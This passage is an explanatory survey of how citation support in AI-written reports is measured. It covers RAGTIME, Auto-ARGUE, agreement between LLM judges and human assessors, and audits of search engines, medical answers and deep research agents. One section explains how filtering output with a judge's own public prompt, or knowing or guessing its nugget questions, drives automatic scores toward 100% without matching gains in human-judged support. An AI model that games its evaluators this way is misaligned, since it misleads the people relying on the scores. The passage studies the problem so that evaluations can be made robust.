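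| Source texts | The same copy for everyone | Each user downloads the pages again |
| Size | 34 requests assessed by people | 63 million web citations with text in the builders' copy |
| Languages | Sources in four, reports in English | Articles in 50 |
| Subjects | News from 2021 to 2024 | Anything in Wikipedia |

RAGTIME's main advantage is that people compared the sentences with their sources. In MegaWika 2, a citation shows only that an editor added it, and audits have found that many cited pages don't fully support their sentences. WiCE adds human judgments to Wikipedia sentences, but on a much smaller scale and only in English.

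Wikipedia covers more topics and languages than RAGTIME. RAGTIME's 34 requests are about recent news, so they can't test how well a system writes about medieval law or organic chemistry, or whether it can write in Khmer. MegaWika 2 has material for all of these, but someone would first have to judge whether the sources support the claims.

A Wikipedia article could also supply a list of required content, because its editors have already decided what to include. A language model could turn the article's statements into questions and answers. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) similarly used a model to write questions for existing reference claims when its evaluation data had no nuggets. But Wikipedia's editors write for a general reader, so a list taken from the article on Machu Picchu might suit a tourist better than an archaeologist. Most models were also trained on Wikipedia, so they may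 answer such questions from memory.

Both kinds of data are hard to reuse for a new system. RAGTIME's nuggets still apply to a new report, but people or a program must judge the report's sentences against the documents they cite. MegaWika 2 also requires new judgments, and it has no nuggets.

The existing judgments can still be used to test programs that check support. NIST's *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) provides the requests and the annotations for each run. *Shared Task*, a call for participation from the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes a 2026 workshop that is giving participants human-judged RAGTIME reports as input for automatic evaluators. Language models wrote these reports, so the sentences contain the kinds of mistakes a checker will meet in practice. The full set also includes 7,961 judgments that a model supplied. Unless these are separated from the human judgments,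 the test will partly measure how well one model agrees with another.

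## Can automatic judges of support be trusted?

People judged only the short reports in RAGTIME, so every score for a long report comes from a language model. A model can rank systems in the right order even if it often misjudges single sentences or gives every system a score that is far too high. Researchers have checked for both problems by having people and models judge the same citations.

### Judging one citation at a time

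In *AttributionBench* (2024), Li, Yue and colleagues combined several existing datasets of claims, sources and human labels to test whether models could judge if a source supported a claim. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two labels) of only about 80%. They examined more than 300 errors and found that most came from overlooked details or from differences between what the model and the annotators could see. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current judges. But a better model would not fix the mismatch in evidence, because annotators can open the whole page and find a line that the model never receives.

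*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's judgments of support with those of NIST's assessors on about 11,000 pairs of an answer sentence and a passage it cites. The answers came from 45 runs on 36 topics, which the organizers took from recent Bing searches such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". The assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, so that a fixed budget could cover more topics. For 22 of the topics, the assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels.

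| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of the pairs. Labeling at random in the same proportions would produce matches about 34% of the time, so the agreement is better than chance but modest. GPT-4o was more lenient, and found no support about half as often as the assessors did. With full support scored as 1 and partial support as 0.5, the assessors' average was 0.53 and GPT-4o's was 0.64.

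For the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of this rise probably came from assessors deferring to GPT-4o, so it isn't good evidence that the model was right.

When GPT-4o and a human assessor disagree, either could be wrong, so Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the pairs again. This person's agreement was 0.27 with GPT-4o and only 0.07 with the original assessors, on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people. That seems too strong, because 0.27 is still weak agreement and one person supplied all the new labels. The sample may also contain mostly contested pairs, since the purpose was to study disagreements. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat one assessor's label as the truth.

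Two of the published examples show why. One answer says that Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" as she matured, and the cited passage quotes someone saying that "now she's way less naive". The assessor chose no support, but GPT-4o's choice of partial support looks right. Another sentence is about both Jake Gyllenhaal and Joe Jonas, but the part of the cited passage shown is only about Gyllenhaal. The assessor chose full support, and GPT-4o again chose partial support.

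Doubtful labels can also change which checker looks best. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues tested 12 language models and one specialized fact checker on examples from 14 benchmarks. About 16% of the examples had ambiguous or wrong labels, enough to change the ranking of the models substantially. A checker that leads by three points may owe its lead to examples that have no clear answer. Seo and colleagues suggest using language models to find the doubtful labels. That makes the search practical, but a person should confirm each case. Otherwise, the cleaned test will favor checkers whose judgments resemble those of the models that cleaned it.

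### Why a poor judge can give a good ranking

Evaluators usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of systems, they check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. The share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

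Thakur and colleagues found a rank correlation (tau) above 0.79 between GPT-4o's and the assessors' rankings of systems, although their labels for individual sentences agreed much less. Each system's score is an average over many sentences, so random errors largely cancel. A judge that is equally lenient with every system also preserves the ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when one system makes more of the mistakes that the judge tends to miss.

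### Auto-ARGUE on the NeuCLIR reports

Auto-ARGUE uses a language model to answer most of ARGUE's questions about each sentence, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The program looks up the other answers, and counts a document as relevant if the nugget list links it to an accepted answer. In the tests below, people wrote the nuggets and the model only did the judging.

Walden and colleagues tried the program on the 51 runs of the NeuCLIR pilot, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. They ranked the 17 runs in each language by the model's scores and by the assessors', and found good agreement, especially on the share of supported sentences. This was a fairly easy test, because the runs came from only four teams, so many were variants of one another, and the program used human judgments of document relevance.

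The agreement also varies from one attempt to the next. *DoGMaTiQ* reports a tau of 0.73 for nugget recall in the original experiment but 0.63 in a later repetition, and attributes the drop to randomness in the model's output and to stricter versions of Auto-ARGUE. A difference of 0.1 between two published taus may therefore mean very little.

### Auto-ARGUE and people on RAGTIME

RAGTIME 2025 was a harder test, with 13 teams and more varied systems. Lawrie and colleagues scored the short reports both ways and found a tau of 0.663 for sentence support and 0.549 for nugget coverage, which they call strong correlations. The rankings agree on about 83% of pairs for support and 77% for coverage. A version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and doesn't penalize swaps between runs with nearly equal scores was lower, at 0.521 and 0.417, so the disagreements aren't confined to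 weak systems or near ties.

The scores themselves differ much more than the rankings.

| Run | Support, Auto-ARGUE | Support, people | Coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Coverage, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cru-ablR-PlaidX-` | 0.934 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.178 |
| `auto_swarm_mt` | 0.929 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.190 |
| `extractive_rag` | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.498 | 0.227 |
| `las_ag_round_robin` | 0.732 | 0.312 | 0.426 | 0.232 |
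| `duth-mlir-pybm25-report` | 0.971 | 0.475 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Auto-ARGUE scores `auto_swarm_mt` 16 points higher than `extractive_rag` on sentence support, but human judges score it four points lower. Someone relying only on Auto-ARGUE would choose the wrong system and expect about 93% of its sentences to be supported, when human judges found support for about half.

Leniency about citations also affects coverage scores, because a nugget counts only if the sentence containing it has adequate support. Auto-ARGUE's combined F1 predicts the human ranking for nugget coverage better (a tau of 0.704) than its coverage score does (0.549), probably because the human coverage scores depend heavily on which citations pass a strict check. Auto-ARGUE's coverage score reflects this less, since its own check accepts most citations.

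Auto-ARGUE's F1 rankings of the short and long reports have a tau of 0.600, and Lawrie and colleagues suspect that noise in the automatic scoring explains much of the difference. Some systems may also be better at one length, but nobody can tell without human scores for the long reports.

### The missing human judgments

The "people" columns in the table are only partly based on human judgments, because GPT-5 Mini supplied the 7,961 judgments of support (32%) that never reached the assessors. On a label-balanced set of 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. The organizers found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work.

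To bound the effect, they recalculated the scores twice, once with every missing pair counted as supported (optimistic) and once with every missing pair counted as unsupported (pessimistic). The table shows how closely each version's ranking of the runs matches the published ranking.

| Version | Tau for sentence support | Tau for nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All missing pairs supported | 0.482 | 0.818 |
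| All missing pairs unsupported | 0.905 | 0.998 |

The published ranking is very close to the pessimistic one. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict, but they still consider the scores highly informative for developers. The ranking for nugget coverage stays fairly stable in both the pessimistic and optimistic cases. For sentence support, however, a tau of 0.482 means that about a quarter of run pairs would swap order in the optimistic case.

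The effect on the scores could be larger still. `cru-ablR-PlaidX-` comes from a team whose short reports have almost exactly one citation per sentence. Suppose that 32% of its pairs were missing and GPT-5 Mini rejected them all. Its published score of 0.643 would then mean that people accepted 0.643/0.682, or 94%, of the pairs they saw, close to Auto-ARGUE's score of 0.934. This is an extreme case. The missing pairs may be unevenly spread across the runs, and a model that found most of the supported pairs in the validation sample would be unlikely to reject nearly all the missing ones unless those were worse. Still, the missing judgments, and not only Auto-ARGUE's leniency, may explain a good deal of the gap between the two scores.

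So the published human scores don't count as strongly as they seem to against the track's remark that citation accuracy is nearly solved. The best way to settle this would be to have people judge the missing pairs.

### Filtering a report with the judge's own prompt

Auto-ARGUE's prompts are public, so a developer can run them before submitting a report. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately with their report-writing system, Crucible. Crucible writes its own list of nugget questions, extracts a sentence and its source for each, and assembles the best sentences into a report. A modified version first ran Auto-ARGUE's citation-support check on each candidate sentence and discarded those that failed.

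On RAGTIME, this verification raised the Auto-ARGUE citation-support score from 0.83 to 0.99. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the NeuCLIR requests, the same kind of verification, combined with a check that each sentence covered its nugget, raised the score from 0.595 to 0.932.

An invented example shows why such a score is hard to interpret. A system produces 100 candidate sentences, and their sources support 60 of them. The judge accepts 54 of these 60, but also 12 of the 40 unsupported ones.

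| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the report | 100 | 66 |
| Really supported | 60 (60%) | 54 (82%) |
| Accepted by the judge | 66 (66%) | 66 (100%) |

The filter makes the report much better, but it also makes the judge useless for measuring the report, because only sentences that the judge accepts are left. The 12 remaining mistakes are the kind it can't detect. If the judge gives the same answers when it is run again, any filtered report will score 100%, however many such mistakes it contains.

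So filtering may well improve reports, but that wouldn't make the score trustworthy. Dietz and colleagues argue that filtering helps. After looking at Crucible's output, they thought that most of the original citations had not been wrong, but that the filter favored sentences whose support was clearly stated in the extracted passage. That would help readers check citations quickly. They also compared two reports on lawsuits against Bayer, one from the basic system and one from a version that used both the filter and the official nuggets. They couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, but one member of the team found the filtered report's citations more faithful. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers one topic and was judged by the people who built the system.

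NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) list two Crucible runs from RAGTIME, `cru-ansR-bareconf-` and `cru-ansR-conf-`, without their settings. Auto-ARGUE's sentence-support score is 0.827 for the first and 0.946 for the second, which would fit a version without the filter and one with it. If so, the filter raised the automatic score by 0.12 and the human score by 0.05, from 0.487 to 0.541. The gain would be real, but less than half as large as Auto-ARGUE's scores suggested.

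Earlier work on search engines found the same combination. As Dietz and colleagues recount, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz reordered search results with UMBRELA, a model-based judge of document relevance, and human assessors confirmed that the results improved. But agreement between the judge's and the humans' rankings of the 60 best systems fell from a tau of 0.89 to 0.63, and for the top ten systems it was only 0.38. The judge agreed least with human assessors on the best systems, where researchers most need to tell real progress from noise.

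Human judgments can reveal differences that an automatic judge no longer detects. Auto-ARGUE scored Crucible's filtered variants between 0.97 and 0.99 on RAGTIME. In another TREC track, where people judged the citations, weighted precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across methods. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a 21-point range suggests that citation support is not a solved problem.

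High scores don't always come from the judge's own prompt. In a 2026 challenge built on RAGTIME, Dietz and Yang left out Crucible's verification step (*Crucible @ Rag4Reports*). A version that copied passages word for word scored 0.965 on sentence support, while one that rewrote them using the same nugget questions scored 0.684. The score for copying is probably accurate, because a document supports its own sentences.

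### Knowing or guessing the nuggets

Dietz and colleagues also tested what happens when a system has the questions it will be graded on. They replaced Crucible's own nuggets with the official ones for NeuCLIR, and nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When they added filtering with the judge's prompts, nugget recall, citation support and the other measures could reach 0.97 to 0.99. They regard these results as artifacts rather than real achievements.

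A competing system is unlikely to be given the official list of nuggets, but it can guess some of them. Without seeing the list, Crucible generated a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, which the assessors had also asked. Guessing well is partly a legitimate skill, since a report writer should anticipate what the reader wants. It becomes a problem when the evaluator's list comes from a similar model with a similar prompt, because the system then only has to predict the questions that model would generate.

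*DoGMaTiQ* tests how well automatic nuggets can replace handwritten ones. A language model summarizes each retrieved document and writes one to six questions with answers. The program then merges questions that mean the same thing, so "305 feet" and "93 meters" can both answer one question about the height of the Statue of Liberty. A small classifier rates each question on 19 qualities, such as clarity and fit with the reader's background, and keeps the 20 best.

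The next table compares RAGTIME rankings based on different nuggets with two reference rankings. Auto-ARGUE judged the reports for every ranking except the fully human reference.

| Source of the nuggets | Tau with human nuggets, judged by Auto-ARGUE | Tau with human nuggets, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.578 |
| DoGMaTiQ with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| DoGMaTiQ with Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |
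| GINGER, an earlier method | 0.640 | 0.421 |

The 0.734 is higher, but the same program judged both sides of that comparison, so its errors partly cancel. Against fully human scoring, DoGMaTiQ's tau is 0.505, not far below the 0.578 for handwritten nuggets. Most of the disagreement with people would therefore remain even if the automatic nuggets matched the handwritten ones exactly, and it seems to come from the automatic judging rather than the choice of questions. Scores for single requests also vary a lot, so automatic nuggets are better for ranking systems over many requests than for grading one report.

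The Llama row shows how circularity can distort an evaluation. Ten runs came from Crucible, which used Llama and, according to Dietz and Yang, nuggets made with DoGMaTiQ. When the evaluation also used Llama to write its nuggets, these runs received inflated scores and formed a separate cluster. *DoGMaTiQ* attributes most of the drop from 0.734 to 0.319 to this overlap. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Llama and Claude versions have the same tau with the fully human ranking. The Claude version agrees better with that ranking only on a measure that gives more weight to the top runs (0.383 against 0.287).

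### Secrets, blind tests and varied judges

Dietz and colleagues propose hiding the nuggets, using several different prompts, and reserving some judging models that developers haven't seen. Secrecy protects against leaks, but someone could still guess what is hidden. It also prevents outsiders from examining the prompts or lists of questions.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the judges themselves. Developers submit a judge as a program, which the organizers run on anonymized reports. The organizers initially keep the human scores private, telling developers only how closely the judge agrees with them, and publish the scores later. Using new topics each year reduces the chance that the answers were in a model's training data. The organizers can also alter the cited documents, for example by adding text designed to fool a judge, and run the stored programs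 again.

Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Farzi and colleagues reused Auto-ARGUE's prompt for sentence support, but replaced Llama 3.3 with Llama 3.1 and added up the verdicts slightly differently. The rank correlation (tau) between their results and Auto-ARGUE's was only 0.465. Even similar judges can therefore disagree a lot, but that doesn't make them independent, because they may still tend to accept the same bad citations.

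A different kind of program may give a better second opinion. *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues) describes a small entailment model submitted to the 2026 challenge. The model checks each cited passage of a report against the first document it cites and does not use nuggets. It came first among the submitted judges with a tau of 0.559, compared with 0.636 for the organizers' Auto-ARGUE and 0.222 for a program that ranked longer reports higher. Auto-ARGUE had the advantage of the official nuggets, and the small model was much worse at ranking the reports on a single topic (0.168 against 0.607).

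Tran and colleagues describe the reference ranking in this challenge as human, while Dietz and Yang describe it as semi-automatic, with Auto-ARGUE doing the judging. Auto-ARGUE's tau of 0.636 suggests that Tran and colleagues are right, since it would be close to 1 if the program were compared with itself. That tau is also close to the 0.622 that Lawrie and colleagues found between Auto-ARGUE's F1 and F1 based on human judgments. Researchers could easily avoid such confusion by stating who or what supplied the reference labels for every published score.

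### Testing a judge on human labels

Anyone who wants to use a judge can measure its errors on claims that people have already compared with their sources. WiCE provides such labels for Wikipedia sentences, and RAGTIME for sentences written by models. The tester gives the judge the same source text that the annotators saw, and calculates two rates. Let *a* be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. In the invented example, *a* is 54/60, or 0.9, and *b* is 12/40, or 0.3. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the sentences in a new report, the share that is really supported is about

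p = (q − b) / (a − b)

For the unfiltered report, *q* is 0.66, so *p* is 0.36/0.6, or 60%, which is correct. A single accuracy figure wouldn't allow this correction, because it doesn't show how many of the errors are false acceptances.

The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new report as on the test data. For the filtered report, *q* is 1, and the formula gives an impossible 117%. The filter has removed every unsupported sentence that the judge could detect, so the judge's real *b* for the remaining unsupported sentences is 1, not 0.3. Similarly, labels for Wikipedia sentences may poorly predict a judge's errors on AI-written reports, which can contain different kinds of mistakes. A tester should therefore have people label at least a sample from each system being compared, including sentences that the judge accepted.

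The tester should first remove unsuitable labels, such as those GPT-5 Mini produced in RAGTIME and the zeros given to nonsensical questions in MegaWika's graded-support set. For new labels, having two people label each pair and a third settle disagreements shows how well people agree and keeps one person's mistake from lowering the automatic judge's score.

Claims with a changed date can serve as training examples, and they can also test a judge without new annotators. Another test is to remove the relevant line from the source and leave the claim unchanged. A judge that still accepts the claim may be relying on what it learned in training, or on the page's general topic, rather than on evidence in the source.

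## How often do AI systems' citations support their claims?

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) conducted an early audit of commercial AI search in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. In February and March 2023, they collected answers from four search engines that write a cited answer instead of listing links. Their 1,450 queries included old Google searches, questions people had just posted on Reddit, and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Crowdworkers, instead of automatic judges, then compared the answers' sentences with the cited pages, using the "according to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues.

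| Engine | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The 51.5% average owes a lot to YouChat, which often gave no citations. The other three engines averaged 65%.

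The engines whose answers people found most useful tended to have the least accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96), although four engines are too few to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because copying text from sources makes citations more accurate but answers less useful. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that its citations supported but that didn't answer the question.

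### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether sources support the statements citing them, and applies it to seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

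An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum. It then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the answer. A statement passed if any of the sources supported it, even if the answer cited that source for a different sentence. GPT-4's verdict matched the majority verdict of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other (85%).

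Four of the five models in the 2024 version had no web access, and between 31% and 59% of the web addresses they gave didn't work. GPT-4 with web search gave working addresses 99% of the time. Its sources supported 69% of its statements, and 54% of its answers were fully supported. Answers averaged about six statements. If each statement had an independent 69% chance of being supported, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers.

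One reason for the unsupported statements is that GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, so every statement in those answers counted as unsupported. If those answers were about as long as the others, they contain roughly two thirds of the unsupported statements, and the sources in the remaining answers supported about 87% of their statements. Readers can notice missing sources immediately, but they have to open a source to find that it doesn't support a statement.

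Support also varied with where the questions came from. The sources cited by GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit.

### Three tests for deep research agents

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents, using a set of 130 research queries. A program matched the sentences in each report with their citations and downloaded the cited pages. Each citation then had to pass three tests:

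- **Link:** the address returns readable content.
- **Relevance:** the page is about the same topic as the sentence, according to an LLM judge.
- **Facts:** the page supports the sentence's specific facts, names and numbers, also according to an LLM judge. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or leaves them out, or if the judge is uncertain.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives an example of a citation that passes the relevance test but fails the fact test. A sentence calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

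| Model | Produced a cited report | Link | Relevance | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
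| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact test. Agents cite pages they have just found, so they have far fewer dead links than corpora built from old Wikipedia citations. The three open models struggled to produce a cited report at all.

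Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5 on facts, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. But each score may be based on a small number of reports. The percentages in the second column are consistent with 30 queries per model, or a multiple such as 60, but not with 130. For example, 25 out of 30 is 83.3%, but no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage.

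### More searching, fewer supported facts

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
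| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22. The average drop was 42 percentage points, given in the paper as "approximately 42%". GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. At every setting, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant.

Most of GPT-5.4's decline happened at the two ends of the range. Its score fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 tool calls and by 20 between 100 and 150, but by only 9 in between. The score at 2 tool calls, 78.6%, is the least certain, because a report based on two searches has few citations. It is consistent with 11 out of 14 citations, and with a sample that small the true rate could be from about 52% to 92%. Claude's scores at 10 and 50 tool calls are consistent with 29 out of 39 citations and 30 out of 49. Its scores are therefore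 uncertain too, but they decline so steadily that chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

GPT-5.4's results are also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. In this experiment, it scored lower than that at every setting above 2. Something other than the amount of searching, perhaps the choice of queries, seems to have changed its score by at least ten points.

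Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Scores may also fall because the test gets harder as reports draw on more sources. The judge compares a sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages fails twice. If models write more such sentences after more searching, their scores will fall even if the sentences are accurate. Judging each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the decline remains.

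### How the method could shift the scores

The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. This is usually enough to identify a page's topic, so the limit probably lowered the relevance scores only slightly. Onweller and colleagues mention the limit only for the relevance test. If it also applied to the fact test, the judge would have missed any figure further down the page, and the fact scores would be too low.

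The rule for matching sentences with citations could raise or lower the scores. A citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph has two sentences of background and a third that reports a figure from a cited page, the page has to support all three. If it doesn't support the background sentences, the score drops, even if the writer never meant the citation to cover them. But a sentence after the last citation isn't matched with any source, so an invented claim there doesn't lower the score.

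The fact judge could also be too strict or too lenient. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, which is enough to catch large errors but not to measure small ones. For example, if a judge's verdicts matched people's in 45 out of 50 cases, its true agreement rate could be from about 79% to 96%.

In the follow-up, Leung and colleagues had eight models judge the same 624 citations, many of which they had deliberately made wrong. According to human-reviewed labels, 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores on the fact test were all between 0.65 and 0.75, too close to say which judge was best. But together with the published agreement scores, the F1 scores imply that the strictest judges accepted about 12% of the citations and the most lenient about 26%. The same reports' scores could therefore more than double depending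 on which model judged them.

The gap between relevance and factual support in the main comparison is probably too large to be explained by these choices alone. But the exact percentages, and the ranking of models that scored within a few points of each other, are much less certain.

### Exact quotes that don't suffice

In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how well 14 models could back their claims with word-for-word quotes (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026). They used 222 questions based on four clinical guidelines, mostly about heart disease and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to write two or three sentences, with a short exact quote after each claim.

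A program checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quote appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotes alone supported everything in the claim. The table gives results for seven of the models as shares of all their claims.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Support found in quotes or guideline sections |
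|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models copied quotes accurately, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quote recommends the aspirin for that purpose but doesn't say when to start.

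The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had received. The last column adds claims for which a second search by a language model found a passage to supply that evidence, which raises Claude Opus 5's figure from 37.1% to 85.1%. The program confirmed only that the added passages were in the guidelines, so 85.1% may be somewhat too high. Still, an evaluator who checked whole sections would rate Claude Opus 5 much higher than one who checked only its quotes.

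Part of the problem was the instruction to keep quotes short. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for quotes that support every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 Mini. Long sentences also contributed. About half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But even for claims under 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotes were sufficient 59% of the time, while GPT-5.4's were sufficient 81% of the time.

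The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with each of two human annotators on about 90% of 70 cases. The annotators were members of the research team, but they didn't see the judge's labels. Two other models also judged the claims. The stricter one, Grok 4.3, rated only 53.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims as fully supported, 20 percentage points less than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Repeating the whole experiment changed the scores less than switching judges did, and Claude Opus 5 scored about 43% in both repetitions.

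Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 are newer than any model Onweller and colleagues tested. All three scored below GPT-5.4 here, so newer models won't necessarily supply better evidence without being asked. Companies have since released stronger models, and these percentages may not apply to them.

### One answer, several scores

These studies give support rates from about 10% to more than 90%, and much of the difference comes from what they count. Suppose a system answers a question with "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931. It closed in 1978 after a flood." It cites two pages at the end of the second sentence. The parish newsletter says that the bridge opened in 1931 and that a flood later closed it, but doesn't give the year of the flood. The council minutes record the closure in 1978 but not the reason. The answer's score depends on the rule:

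- Liu and colleagues would give it 1 out of 2 for its sentences. The first has no citation, and the two pages together support the second.
- They would give it 2 out of 2 for its citations, because each page supplies a necessary part of the second sentence.
- SourceCheckup would give it 3 out of 3, because each of the three facts appears on at least one of the pages.
- Onweller and colleagues would give it 1 out of 4. Their rule compares each sentence with each page separately, and only the newsletter supports a whole sentence, the first one.

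The same answer therefore scores 25%, 50% or 100%. Real answers raise the same problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that most supported claims in chatbot answers were supported by a cited source, but often one cited elsewhere in the answer. Some were supported only by pages the chatbot had found but never cited. SourceCheckup would accept a page cited elsewhere in the answer, but a test of each claim's own citation would not.

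Zhang and colleagues measured how much results can depend on the rule for matching citations to claims. If a citation covers only the nearest claim, GPT-4.1 Mini cited a source for 50% of its claims. If a citation can cover up to five preceding claims, the share is 86%, because the model often puts all its citations at the end. The rule made almost no difference for most of the other models, so changing it also changes how models compare.

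The studies also asked different kinds of questions. In the 2023 audit, citations fully supported 63% of sentences in responses to Google searches with short factual answers, but 44% in responses to the Oxford essay questions. An increase from 51.5% in 2023 to 77% in 2026 would therefore not show that citations had improved. RAGTIME's best human score of 64% is not directly comparable either, because it came from a different rule. Measuring progress would require running old and new systems on the same questions and scoring them with the same rule and judge.

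### Do readers check?

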